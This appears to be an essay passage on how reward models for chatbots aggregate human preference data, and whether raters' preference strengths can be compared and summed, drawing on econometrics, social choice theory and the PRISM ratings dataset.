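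Econometricians have long known this problem. Kenneth Train's textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) calls the size of the random component the scale parameter, and explains that a logit model can estimate only the ratio of a person's tastes to this parameter. Suppose an economist fits the same model to commuters in two cities and finds that travel time has half as much effect on choices in one of them. People there may mind a long journey half as much, or things the economist didn't record, such as crowding, may affect their choices twice as much. To estimate the relative noise in the two cities' choices, the economist has to assume something about tastes, for instance that they are the same in both cities.

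Guidelines for raters make consistency a worse measure of preference strength, because they increase consistency on purpose. NVIDIA's rule that the shorter of two otherwise equal responses should win is easy to apply. If raters always follow it, the plain loss widens the gap between the two responses' rewards as though the raters strongly preferred brevity. A graded label would at least have recorded the preference as "slightly better".

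### Pooling raters who differ

Developers usually pool choices from many raters, which causes a separate error even if all raters are equally consistent. Suppose that four raters favour poem A over poem B by a gap of 0.5, a fifth favours B by a gap of 4, and consistency is 1 for all of them, so that the gaps can be added. The gaps sum to 2 in favour of B, so B should win. But each of the four picks A 62.2% of the time and the fifth picks A 1.8% of the time. The average is 50.2%, so the pooled choices slightly favour A.

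Changing the fifth rater's gap hardly matters:

| Fifth rater's gap | Sum of the five gaps | Pooled choices for A | Gap fitted to the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | 55.2% | +0.21 |
| −4 | −2 | 50.2% | +0.01 |
| −10 | −8 | 49.8% | −0.01 |
| −400 | −398 | 49.8% | −0.01 |

If a rater already picks B 98% of the time, caring more can raise that rate by at most two percentage points, which moves the average of a pool of five by less than half a point. If the other four raters had gaps of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the pooled rate for A would stay above 51%, and A would win however strongly the fifth rater objected. Pooling plain choices handles opposing raters much as the margin loss handles conflicting grades, with a limit on how much each opponent can contribute.

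The ceiling does some good when raters differ in consistency. If the fifth rater's −4 came from a mild preference and very careful choices, its influence should be limited. But nobody can tell from the pooled data whether it did, or even that the raters disagree, because five raters who each lean towards A by 0.006 would produce the same 50.2%.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, study how well the pooled fit recovers the population's average utility when users' utilities differ. In their example, 70% of users favour an option by 1 and the rest oppose it by a larger amount, M. If M is 10, the average utility is 0.7 − 3, or −2.3, but 51.2% of choices still favour the option. The pooled fit therefore ranks it above the alternative, as it would for any larger M.

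They also derive a general formula for the case in which a response's utility is a weighted sum of its features and the feature differences between paired responses are normally distributed. The pooled fit then points in the same direction as a weighted average of the users' utilities. Each user's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the comparisons, where p is the chance that the user picks a given response. This product is 0.25 when the user is equally likely to pick either response and about 0.01 when they choose the same way 99% of the time, so users who choose more consistently get less weight.

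The most decided users keep some influence under the formula, although Aouad and colleagues say it ignores them altogether in the limit. The weight multiplies a user's utilities, and for very decided users it shrinks in inverse proportion to those utilities, so the product levels off instead of vanishing. Someone who cares ten times as much as an already decided user has about the same influence, as with the fifth rater in the table.

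Their remedy, the sign estimator, changes the loss. The plain loss fits the reward model to the rate at which people choose each response, and disagreement distorts that rate. The sign estimator counts only whether the model scores the chosen response higher, so training pushes the model to agree with the majority on each pair. This identifies the response with the higher average utility if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that for every user who likes a response more than average, another likes it less by the same amount. Symmetric deviations cancel, so choices split evenly when two responses have equal average utility, and otherwise the response with the higher average gets more than half the choices.

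The estimator recovers the average user's ranking of responses. If utility is a weighted sum of features, it also recovers the direction of the average weights, which gives the relative sizes of the gaps in utility between responses but not their overall size. Chatbot developers can manage without the overall size because they choose how heavily to penalise drift from the original model.

The symmetry assumption, which is familiar in economics and which Aouad and colleagues call mild, excludes the most important cases for a utilitarian, those in which a small group with a lot at stake opposes a large group with little at stake. With four raters at +0.5 and one at −4, A is expected to win 50.2% of choices, so the sign estimator picks A even though the average preference favors B. It also gets the 70/30 example that motivates the paper wrong, because on a single pair it always ranks the two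 responses in the same order as the plain loss. The two methods can disagree only when one scoring rule has to fit many pairs.

To test the method, the researchers simulated 200 people by prompting GPT-4o-mini, each time with a summary of one real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data, they recorded the probability that each persona preferred one response to the other. They fitted utilities to these probabilities and treated the average across personas as the truth. They then sampled individual choices, pooled them, and trained on them with each loss. Training with the plain loss gave a direction 63 degrees from that of the true average (90 would mean no relation), and the two disagreed about the better response on roughly 12% of pairs. The sign estimator reduced these figures to 41 degrees and 8%. It also did better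 than a method that sorts users into two, three or five groups and fits a separate model to each, even though that method uses information about who made each choice.

The gain is large, and the personas' utilities were not constructed to be symmetric. But the test assumes that preference strengths are comparable between personas. The estimator's model gives every user the same amount of choice noise. The test also derives each persona's "true" utility from how decisively GPT-4o-mini chose on its behalf, so a persona that the model happened to play more decisively would count as having stronger preferences.

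### A spelling error and a dangerous dose

Whitfill and Slocum raise an objection that applies even to a single, perfectly consistent rater. If two responses differed only in that one had an obvious spelling error, people would pick the better one nearly 100% of the time. They would do the same if one response to a health question gave accurate information and the other gave dangerous advice, so the Bradley-Terry model would assign the two improvements equal importance.

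The spelling error example violates Debreu's condition. Suppose people choose a clean answer over a misspelt copy of it 98% of the time, and a rival answer, as good as the clean one, over a weaker answer 75% of the time. Debreu's condition then requires them to choose the clean answer over the rival at least as often as they choose the misspelt copy over the weaker answer. But they choose the clean answer over the rival only 50% of the time, and the misspelt copy would probably still beat the weaker answer, perhaps 71% of the time, so no single scale of utility differences can produce these choices.

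People can reject a typo as consistently as they reject dangerous advice, because the versions with and without the typo are so alike that the error stands out. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) notes that Debreu's model and others like it ignore how different the options are. In the paper's own model, the chance of choosing correctly depends on the difference in utility divided by a measure of how different the options are. Suppose a typo lowers utility by 0.2 units and the two versions are 0.05 apart, while dangerous advice lowers it by 20 units and the two responses are 5 apart. The ratio is 4 in both cases, so the model predicts equally reliable choices.

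A defender of plain choices can reply that a reward model has to give every response one score that fits all the comparisons involving it. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, describe standard training as relying entirely on the reward model's generalisation between comparisons to learn how strong preferences are. (They propose adding other evidence, such as how quickly raters respond.)

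In the example, the best-fitting gap between the clean answer and its misspelt copy is 3.9 when raters compare only those two. Adding the rival, which ties with the clean answer and beats the misspelt copy just 55% of the time, lowers the gap to 1.5 if raters compare all three pairs equally often. With ten such rivals it falls to about 0.5, close to the 0.2 inferred from the rivals alone. The gap for the dangerous advice stays at 3.9 however many rivals there are, because every accurate answer beats it 98% of the time. Comparisons with other answers therefore distinguish the two cases, although the direct comparisons look identical.

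A reward model can also apply these inferred strengths to pairs that only one person has judged, if it has learned to detect spelling errors and medical errors across prompts. Developers might compare the two kinds of error by asking raters to choose between a misspelt answer with the right dose and a polished answer with the wrong one. Most would pick the misspelt answer, which would show that they consider the wrong dose worse than the typo.

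How well this reply works depends on which comparisons the data contain. If developers mostly pair near-identical responses, there are few comparisons with other responses to correct the gap. And if people choose every accurate answer over the dangerous one 98% of the time, that shows only that the dangerous one is a good deal worse. Measuring how much worse requires intermediate cases over which people waver, for the same reason that Goodman and Markowitz needed intermediate options to count levels. Raters could compare the polished wrong answer with correct answers containing five, twenty or a hundred spelling errors, and the number at which they started to waver would measure how bad they consider the wrong dose. But if the dose could kill, most people would choose the correct answer as long as they could still read it, so their choices would give only a minimum for how bad they consider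 it.

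## What adding strengths across people requires

No matter how many of Ben's choices a developer records, they measure his preferences only relative to one another. To add them to Ana's, the developer needs a unit that both people share. The conditions for having one are studied in social choice theory, the field concerned with rules for turning many people's preferences into a single ranking. Economists in this field usually imagine a planner with a table of utilities, one number for each person in each outcome, and ask which comparisons between those numbers are meaningful.

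### Which numbers carry information

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, answer by listing the changes that leave the information in such a table intact. If the planner knows only the order of each person's options, any change that keeps the order gives an equivalent table, and a rule must rank the outcomes the same way on both. The less the planner knows, the more tables are equivalent and the fewer rules pass the test.

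In the earlier example, Ana's utilities were 7 for short answers and 5 for long ones, and Ben's were 4 and 5, so short answers had the higher total, 11 to 10. The table below gives one equivalent set of numbers for each kind of information. In it, *u* is any of the original numbers, multipliers must be positive, and a subscript *i* marks a constant that may differ from person to person.

| What the planner knows | Changes allowed | Equivalent numbers (short, long) | New totals |
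|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's order (ordinal, no comparison) | Any order-preserving change, separate for each person | Ana 2, 1; Ben 0, 50 | 2, 51 |
| Each person's spacing (cardinal, no comparison) | a_i + b_i × u | Ana 7, 5; Ben 12, 15 | 19, 20 |
| Who is better off, but not by how much (level comparability) | One order-preserving change for everybody | Ana 11, 10; Ben 0, 10 | 11, 20 |
| Whose gain is larger (unit comparability) | a_i + b × u | Ana 14, 10; Ben 108, 110 | 122, 120 |
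| Both (full comparability) | a + b × u | Ana 24, 20; Ben 18, 20 | 42, 40 |

With the information in the first three rows, an equivalent table reverses the result, so the total is meaningless. In the last two rows, every allowed change uses the same multiplier for both people, so short answers win whichever version the planner picks. The separate constants in the fourth row don't change the result, just as adding 100 to both of Ben's numbers didn't earlier.

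Comparing levels means comparing how well off people are, while comparing units means comparing how much they gain or lose. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, illustrate a level comparison with the remark that either of them is better off than the average slave in ancient Rome. They illustrate a unit comparison with a man who gives five dollars towards mosquito nets because he believes that he loses far less than a child gains. A utilitarian needs only unit comparisons. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off person needs level comparisons, and would choose long answers here, because Ben has only 4 if the answers are short and nobody has less than 5 if they are long.

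### Why each person's own scale is not enough

It might seem that a planner who knows the spacing of everyone's options, and not just the order, should be able to do better than a vote. In 1970 Amartya Sen proved otherwise, by extending a famous result of Kenneth Arrow's. Arrow had considered rules that rank three or more options and meet four conditions:

1. The rule works for every possible combination of preferences.
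2. If everybody prefers x to y, the rule ranks x above y.
3. The ranking of x and y depends only on people's utilities for x and y (independence).
4. No single person's preferences always prevail.

If utilities are ordinal and the planner cannot compare them between people, no rule meets all four conditions. Sen showed that this is still true when each person's utilities are cardinal but cannot be compared between people.

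The reason is the third condition. When the planner ranks short against long answers, it uses only two numbers from Ana, 7 and 5. Multiplying them by 500 and subtracting 2,500 turns them into 1,000 and 0. A cardinal scale without comparison between people allows this change, so the rule has to treat an Ana who prefers short answers by 2 exactly like an Ana who prefers them by 1,000. It can use only the direction of her preference. According to d'Aspremont and Gevers, a meaningful comparison of gains takes at least three measurements. Ben's halfway score for medium-length answers is real information about him, but independence forbids using it to decide between short and long.

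A planner can drop independence. The plain loss in effect does this when raters compare every pair equally often, which is why adding a third poem to the earlier example could make the minority's favourite win. But the third poem then affects the result without any evidence that its influence reflects how much the minority cares.

List (2002) points out in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* that a line with the same meaning for everyone, such as the boundary between pleasure and pain, is also enough to escape Arrow's result, without a common unit. A rule could rank options first by how many people end up above the line. NVIDIA's option "neither response is valid" marks a similar line, but for the quality of answers rather than anyone's welfare. Counting the people above a line is very different from a utilitarian sum, because it ignores how far above or below the line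 they are.

### How a common unit leads to the sum

d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that, with comparable units, the utilitarian sum is the only rule that meets independence and three other conditions. The first is a strong form of Arrow's second condition: an option that is better for somebody and worse for nobody must rank higher. The second is anonymity, which means that the ranking does not depend on who has which utility. The third is that the ranking must stay the same under every change in the unit-comparability row of the table.

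They adapt their proof from one by the mathematician John Milnor, and with two people it takes only a few steps. Suppose for a moment that Ben gives long answers a 6 instead of a 5, so that both options total 11:

1. Short answers give Ana 7 and Ben 4. By anonymity, an option that gives Ana 4 and Ben 7 is exactly as good.
2. Compare that option with long answers, which give Ana 5 and Ben 6. Each person's zero point is arbitrary, so subtract 4 from both of Ana's numbers and 6 from both of Ben's. The first option becomes 0 and 1, and long answers become 1 and 0.
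3. These differ only in who gets the 1, so by anonymity they are equally good, and short and long answers are too.

Ben's real score for long answers is 5, which is worse for him than 6 and no different for Ana. Long answers therefore rank below short ones, which matches their totals of 10 and 11. With more people, repeating these steps shows that any two options with equal totals are tied.

The argument needs a shared unit once it assumes anonymity, because exchanging Ana's 7 for Ben's 4 makes sense only if both scales have the same unit. If Ben's utilities could be tripled and still represent the same facts, the winner would depend on which scale was used, and the only consistent rules left would be Arrow's dictatorships.

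The theorem is a conditional one. It gives no reason to think that anybody has comparable units, and it does not rule out other principles for a planner who knows more. Someone who can also compare levels may care whether a gain goes to a person who is already well off, and Rawls and Sen both criticised utilitarianism for neglecting this. d'Aspremont and Gevers agree that it does, and trace the neglect to the assumption that only units are comparable. They also doubt that a planner would ever be in that position, since anyone able to compare people's gains could probably compare their levels as well. (Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is another route to a sum, from assumptions about choice under risk, but it leaves each person's weight open unless their utilities are already comparable.)

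### Can anyone know the unit?

In 1871 the economist William Stanley Jevons wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another, and that nobody would ever discover the difference if it applied to every feeling in the same proportion. Ben's multiplier is such a proportion. Lionel Robbins took up the point in 1932, in a passage that List quotes: "Introspection does not enable A to measure what is going on in B's mind". For Robbins, comparisons of satisfaction were value judgments, which economists may make as citizens but cannot establish as scientists.

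Robbins did not think this put an end to practical advice. According to Rothbard's *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956), Robbins held that one ethical assumption was enough, namely that people in similar circumstances have an equal capacity for satisfaction. In his 1938 comment *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Robbins accordingly called the practical implications of his dispute with the economist Roy Harrod very slender. Rothbard found the assumption hard to make sense of, and it does look odd as a value judgment. Equal respect for Ana and Ben is a good reason to give them one vote each, but not to believe that they care equally about the length of an answer. If they don't, a sum that assumes they do would be wrong.

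I. M. D. Little thought that sceptics about comparing utility between people were really doubting the existence of other minds. If a man's words and behaviour are good evidence that he has a mind, they are also good evidence of whether he is happy or miserable, and calling him miserable already means that he is more miserable than people usually are. In *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability of Utility*, Narens and Luce (1983) quote this reply and accept that people make such comparisons with some success. For example, a husband gives something up because it means more to his wife, and the longer two people know each other, the more they agree on whose preference is stronger. Narens and Luce suspect that this growing agreement is the main reason people believe in comparability, and they show that it is weaker evidence for comparability than it seems.

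Suppose a concert ticket is worth 2 to Ana on her scale and 1 to Ben on his. When Ana imagines Ben's feelings, she triples his numbers, and when Ben imagines Ana's, he divides hers by three. Ana then compares 2 with 3, Ben compares 2/3 with 1, and both conclude that Ben should have the ticket. If each had used the other's numbers unchanged, both would have concluded that Ana should have it. Whenever each person's conversion is the reverse of the other's, they agree on every comparison, whatever the conversion is. Similarly, raters who discuss examples together until their grades match could have agreed on a different conversion.

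Harsanyi appealed to scientific method. He wrote in 1955 that if two people show similar behaviour in every relevant respect, supposing a hidden difference between them is "a completely gratuitous hypothesis". In his 1986 essay "Judging Interpersonal Interests", the philosopher Donald Davidson gave the sceptic's answer, that there may be no scientific reason to postulate either a difference or a sameness. The principle is also least useful when people's preferences conflict, which is when a utilitarian most needs to compare their strength. If Ana prefers brevity and Ben prefers detail, they are not similar in every relevant respect, and the principle doesn't determine how the strength of her preference compares with the strength of his.

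Davidson thought that we already compare people's preferences with our own when we attribute preferences to them. To work out from Ben's behaviour what he believes and wants, an interpreter has to read him as broadly like herself, using her own beliefs and values as the standard. On this view, she doesn't need to find a common scale afterwards, because she has already placed his preferences on hers. Yet she could surely understand everything Ben wants, and in what order, while remaining unsure whether his wants are twice or half as strong as hers. Davidson's argument makes it harder to regard other minds as inaccessible, but it is much less clear that it shows how to measure the strength of one person's wants against another's.

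List develops the parallel with language and concedes more to the sceptic. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that no evidence about a foreign speaker's behaviour can settle whether his word "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". People still translate it as "rabbit" because that is simpler. List thinks that the evidence likewise doesn't determine the multipliers for people's utilities, but that it is reasonable to fix them by assuming that similar signs express similar feelings, unless there is evidence against this. This explains how comparisons are possible, but a convention chosen for its simplicity is a weak basis for deciding whose interests to sacrifice. A different convention, equally consistent with the evidence, could reverse the decision, and the person who loses can fairly ask why simplicity should count against them.

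The unit might also come from the idea of preference satisfaction itself. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, asks what follows if welfare is only the satisfaction of preferences, not any feeling that accompanies it. People at the bottom of their rankings have no satisfied preferences, so none of them can be worse off than another. By the same reasoning, everyone at the top is equally well off. Hausman concludes that if preferences are cardinal and have a top and a bottom, the only correct way to compare them is the zero-one rule, which sets everyone's worst conceivable outcome at 0 and their best at 1. If there is no top or bottom, no comparison is possible.

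Suppose that on the original numbers Ana's conceivable outcomes span 1,000 points and Ben's span 200. The zero-one rule then shrinks her preference for short answers from 2 to 0.002 and his for long answers from 1 to 0.005, so long answers now win. This happens because Ben can imagine less bliss or less misery than Ana can, which seems an absurd reason for his taste in answers to count for more. Hausman agrees that such results are unacceptable, and he rejects the theory that welfare is preference satisfaction because he thinks a theory of welfare has to allow acceptable comparisons. In a critical note on his article, Ruth Weintraub argues that his case for the zero-one rule fails, and that his test for theories of welfare, if sound, would also undermine other plausible theories. If she is right about the rule, a preference utilitarian can avoid his conclusion but still has no unit for comparing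 strengths between people.

### Preferences about being someone else

Harsanyi, and later the legal scholar Matthew Adler, tried to base interpersonal comparisons on extended preferences, which rank whole situations, including who one is and what one wants. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (Adler, 2014) describes the difficulty they wanted to solve, which is that an ordinary preference relates one person to some outcomes, while an interpersonal comparison involves several people. In an example from Greaves and Lederman, Makena prefers meat to fish and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Makena might also prefer being Makena, with her tastes, eating meat, to being Laurence, with his tastes, eating fish. If she can rank lotteries over such situations, her preferences provide units for measuring preference strength that apply to both of them.

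It is strange to speak of Makena being Laurence, since she could not possibly be him. Greaves and Lederman don't regard this as fatal, because people have many preferences about things they can't bring about. They think the problem arises when different people's extended preferences conflict. Harsanyi believed that everyone would share the same extended preferences if the situations were described fully enough, including the upbringing and biology that cause people's tastes. In *Extended preferences*, Broome (1998) replies that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. Knowing precisely which upbringing would make anybody love meat does not give anybody a preference between being a meat-lover with a steak and a fish-lover with a trout.

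Without such agreement, Greaves and Lederman argue, the approach faces one of several problems. Its measure of welfare may contradict people's preferences about their own lives, as it would if Laurence preferred eating fish but enough others would rather be Laurence eating meat. It may leave most comparisons between people undecided, for instance by counting only those on which everyone's extended preferences agree. Or it may have to accept that preferences and welfare depend on each other in a circle, with no independent support. They think that a defender of preference satisfaction should find another way to compare welfare between people. In a companion paper on how to combine conflicting extended preferences, they find that Arrow's theorem applies to these preferences too.

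### Rough comparisons

Sen argued that we can compare some totals without the exact exchange rate between Ana's utility and Ben's that most of the proposals above look for. He gave the example of Nero, who enjoyed the burning of Rome. We can be sure that the total welfare of the Romans fell without knowing exactly how Nero's pleasure converts into other people's pain, because every remotely plausible rate gives the same answer. Under this approach, which Sen called partial comparability, the planner considers a range of possible multipliers and ranks one option above another only if it has the larger total for every multiplier in the range.

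For Ana and Ben, short answers win if Ben's multiplier is below 2. A planner who is confident that it lies between 0.5 and 1.5 can therefore choose short answers, but one who is confident only that it lies between 1 and 3 has to leave the two options unranked. In *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2010) develops a related model in which some people are better off than others and some pairs cannot be compared, and argues that it fits ordinary intuitions about comparison.

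Excluding a multiplier of 1,000 is itself an interpersonal comparison, so a thorough sceptic will ask what justifies the range. But the sceptic then has to claim that Nero's delight might outweigh the suffering of a whole city, and very few people can believe that. Partial comparability is therefore the most defensible of these positions, although it can't settle close cases. On this view, developers don't need preference-strength labels to fix each rater's unit exactly, only to narrow the range enough to decide the question.

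### One rater's grades as a ruler

Before comparing raters, it is worth asking how far grades go towards a scale for a single rater. The relevant theory is difference measurement, which Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky set out in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). It starts from judgments that one difference is at least as large as another, and asks when numbers can represent them so that larger differences between numbers match larger differences between things. In simplified form, the judgments have to meet these conditions:

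1. They put all differences in a single consistent order.
2. Reversing the pairs reverses the order. If A exceeds B by more than C exceeds D, then going from A down to B is a bigger loss than going from C down to D.
3. Differences add up. If A exceeds B by at least as much as D exceeds E, and B exceeds C by at least as much as E exceeds F, then A exceeds C by at least as much as D exceeds F.
4. The options are fine-grained enough to match any smaller difference inside a larger one.
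5. No difference is infinitely larger than another.

When all of these conditions hold, the numbers form an interval scale, with only the zero point and the unit left open. Judgments about strength can therefore put one person's preferences on such a scale, which Allen thought no act of choice could do.

Grades fail the third condition, that equal parts make equal wholes, if equal grades are taken to mean equal differences. In the earlier example, "slightly better" starts at a gap of 0.5, "better" at 1.5 and "much better" at 3. If three answers are 0.6 apart at each step, the rater calls each one "slightly better" than the next, and also calls the first "slightly better" than the last, since their gap is 1.2. If three other answers are 1.4 apart at each step, the rater again calls each one "slightly better" than the next, but calls the first "better" than the last, since their gap is 2.8.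 Each grade therefore has to be read as a range that includes differences of quite different sizes.

With enough options, the bands can still yield a fine scale. A researcher could look for a chain of answers in which each is only just "slightly better" than the next, and count the steps until the first is "much better" than the last. With the thresholds above, the count would be six, so "much better" would start at six times the strength of "slightly better" for this rater. Just-noticeable differences work on the same principle, but use a barely noticeable change instead of a change of grade.

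A dataset with only two responses to each prompt contains no such chains. It has one strength band for each pair, and the pairs come from different prompts, so only the rater's use of the same words links the scale for poems to the scale for payroll formulas. For a developer who only wants to know which of a rater's preferences are strong and which are weak, the rough order may be enough, provided the rater uses the words consistently across subjects.

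### The same thresholds for everyone

Between raters, grades run into Jevons's problem directly. Suppose each rater reports a grade whenever the difference in utility passes that rater's threshold for it. The table below gives two accounts of Ben, both compatible with everything that he says:

| | Ana | Ben | Ben × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" starts at | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "Better" starts at | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
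| "Much better" starts at | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Difference between short and long answers | 2 for short | 1 for long | 3 for long |
| Grade reported | Short is "better" | Long is "slightly better" | Long is "slightly better" |

If the first account of Ben is right, short answers have the larger total by 1, and if the second is right, long answers do. Multiplying his utilities and thresholds by the same number never changes the grade of any pair, so collecting more graded pairs cannot show which account is right. Grades alone therefore give the planner at best a cardinal scale for each person and no comparison between people, which is the second row of the earlier table.

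Assume that Ana and Ben pass from one grade to the next at the same real strength. Ben's thresholds can then move only if Ana's move with them, so any multiplier has to apply to both, and we have the information in the unit-comparability row. List proves the general version of this. He considers any observable sign that grows with the difference between a person's utilities, such as facial expressions or how spontaneously someone chooses, and shows that unit comparability follows if differences of the same size produce the same sign in everybody. But he classes this condition as non-empirical, because it can never be established from the signs themselves.

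A reported grade is a coarse sign of this kind. Treating Ben's "much better" as equal to Ana's is like translating another speaker's "rabbit" as "rabbit", which on List's account is a sensible starting point until there is evidence against it. Every loss that uses grades makes this assumption, including the ordinal loss with its single set of thresholds. Learning the thresholds from data fits them to the pool of raters as a whole, but does not test whether each rater shares them.

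The assumption that raters share thresholds can still be partly tested. The ratios between one rater's thresholds don't depend on the unit, so long chains of comparisons could reveal them. Suppose Ben needs only three of his "slightly better" steps to reach "much better", and Ana needs six. Then they can't share every threshold. If they share the first, Ben says "much better" at half the strength that Ana does. If they share the last, his "slightly better" starts at twice the strength of hers. Ben's multiplier therefore differs by a factor of two depending on which threshold they share, and somebody has to choose. Matching ratios wouldn't show that the thresholds are shared, because multiplying all of Ben's thresholds by three would leave his ratios unchanged.

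Even if all raters share the same thresholds, a grade gives only a range for the strength of a preference. In the earlier example of 100 raters, sixty called poem A "slightly better" and forty called poem B "significantly better". With the same three thresholds, each of the sixty has a preference between 0.5 and 1.5, so their total is between 30 and 90. Each of the forty has a preference of at least 3, so their total is at least 120. B wins wherever the raters fall within these ranges, and no one needs to decide that a strong grade counts for exactly three weak ones. If seventy raters had backed A and thirty had backed B, the totals would be 35 to 105 for A and at least 90 for B, and the grades could not show which total was larger.

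This is an example of partial comparability, and it tolerates some disagreement about what the words mean. In the first case, B still wins if the forty use "significantly better" for strengths of 2.25 and above, three-quarters of the threshold the calculation assumed. If they use it for strengths of 1.5 and above, B's guaranteed total drops to 60 and B might not win. A developer therefore needs to know roughly how much raters' thresholds differ. How much difference is acceptable depends on how lopsided the grades are.

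The bands, however, favour strong minorities. The top grade has no upper limit, so a single rater who says "significantly better" might care more than the other ninety-nine put together. A developer can therefore use the grades to show that a strong minority should win, but can't show that it should lose without setting a ceiling on how much anyone can care about a poem. Such a ceiling is easy to defend for poems, but choosing one for the student who needs to hear about the Pell Grant means deciding in advance how much university can matter to her.

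### Strength of what?

Adding strengths across people assumes that the raters' grades measure the same kind of thing, but raters can interpret "how much better?" in several ways. It can refer to felt intensity, the pleasure or irritation that an answer produces. This is what Edgeworth meant by utility, and Ng (1997) has urged economists to return to it, arguing for happiness over preference and for a cardinal measure that allows comparison between people. A strong preference need not involve a strong feeling, however, since someone may strongly prefer that a chatbot give accurate answers to strangers and feel nothing when it does. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* instead defines utility as the intensity of a person's preferences, but this definition still requires a way to test which of two preferences is more intense.

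Economists usually base the test on choices under risk. Suppose Ben likes long answers best and short ones least, and can either have medium-length answers for certain or gamble on getting long or short ones. He might accept the gamble only when the chance of long answers reaches 70%. Expected utility theory then puts medium at 0.7 on a scale from 0 for short to 1 for long, so the step from short to medium is more than twice the step from medium to long. Yet when asked about his satisfaction, he may sincerely place medium exactly halfway, as in the earlier example. The two results may differ because he hates the prospect of ending up with short answers.

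Both scales are cardinal and describe the same man. Bernoulli's hypothesis is the claim that ratios of differences on the risk-based scale are also ratios of differences in welfare. Greaves and Lederman note that Sen and the economist John Weymark have contested it, while Broome and Greaves have defended it. If it is false, a sum of risk-based utilities mixes people's attitudes to gambling with their welfare. The grading forms described earlier don't mention gambles, so a developer can't assume that the answers follow the risk-based scale, though some raters' answers might.

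A third possibility, and the most likely one under guidelines like NVIDIA's, is judged importance, the rater's estimate of how much the difference matters to the person who asked. When Ana and Ben grade the same pair this way, they are estimating one quantity, like two surveyors estimating the height of the same hill. Differences between their thresholds are then measurement errors, which a developer can reasonably average out. The developer doesn't need to know anything about the raters' minds except how they use the words.

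But averaging doesn't produce a utilitarian sum either. Ana and Ben's shared estimate concerns only the person who asked, while a utilitarian sum covers everyone who asks. Weighing a payroll clerk's loss from a wrong formula against a poet's loss from a clumsy rhyme requires a common unit. If raters supply it by calling one loss larger, they are making the interpersonal comparison themselves, based on what they imagine strangers would feel or want. Their judgments are no worse than the planner's, but they are open to every doubt that Robbins and Hausman raised, and raters usually know nothing about the clerk or the poet except what is in the prompt.

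## Whether two raters mean the same by "significantly better"

Suppose Ana grades one response "significantly better" in 10% of her pairs, and Ben does so in 40% of his. Ben may care more about the answers than Ana does, he may use the phrase for differences that Ana would only call "better", or he may have been given more pairs in which one response was much worse than the other. A utilitarian should give his grades extra weight only if he cares more, but a loss that uses grades gives them extra weight in all three cases. A developer needs evidence beyond the grades to tell which explanation is right.

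### Ratings of AI answers

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that are closer to personal preferences than NVIDIA's grades are. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who talked to 21 language models about topics they chose and scored 68,371 responses. Participants moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", with no guidelines on what makes a response good. The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show them the number.

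The researchers chose a slider partly because it captures how intense a preference is, although they concede that its scores are less comparable between people than rankings are. One of their two measures of welfare still averages scores across a group, which treats one participant's point as equal to another's. The other counts how often people gave a model their top score, so it avoids the problem by ignoring intensity.

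In the PRISM data, the spread of a person's scores depends on what they are scoring. In the first turn of a conversation, participants compared responses from up to four different models. In later turns they compared two responses from the model they had liked best, and their scores were closer together. The same people were using the same slider, so the spread probably narrowed because the responses were more alike. Since participants wrote their own prompts, two of them rarely scored the same text, and someone with widely spread scores may have asked questions that some models handled badly. Some participants did ask nearly identical questions; for example, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that preferences still differed in such cases, but people may have disagreed about the answers rather than used the slider differently.

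In a workshop paper, Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tried to measure how PRISM participants differ in their use of the slider. He trained a single reward model on everyone's choices and then fitted two numbers to each of 1,394 participants:

score = slope × reward + offset

The offset is the score a person gives to a response with a reward of 0, and the slope is how many points they add for each extra unit of reward. A different offset doesn't affect how a utilitarian sum ranks responses, because it adds the same amount to all of a person's scores, but a different slope can. If Ana's slope is 10 and Ben's is 30, a reward gap of 1 becomes 10 points in her scores and 30 in his, so his preference counts three times as much as hers.

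With one slope and one offset for everybody, the typical error in predicting a score was 25.5 points. Giving each person their own slope and offset cut it by 8.6%, to 23.3. Raj pulled each person's slope and offset towards the group average, because most people had given too few scores for a reliable estimate. Separate offsets alone reduced the error by 7.5%, and separate slopes alone by only 0.7%. Most of the measurable difference between participants is therefore in the offsets, which are harmless.

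Even the best predictions missed by 23 points, so the reward model captures little of what moves these scores. Stretching a weak prediction can't improve it much, so a small improvement doesn't mean that people's slopes are nearly the same. Raj reports that most of the variation in slopes reflects real differences between participants, not noise in their ratings, but it is hard to know what those differences are. A participant who moves the slider boldly but has unusual tastes gets a small slope, because their scores don't follow a reward learned from everyone else. Participants who care a great deal get large slopes, but so do those who merely like the ends of the scale.

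Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English explained these differences. Only the effect of gender on the offset remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. A developer therefore couldn't correct for scale use from a rater's background, at least among English-speaking crowdworkers like these. The personal differences did persist through the study, since numbers fitted to earlier ratings improved predictions of later ones by 7.6%. But the task took an average of 70 minutes, so this is not evidence that someone uses a scale the same way from month to month.

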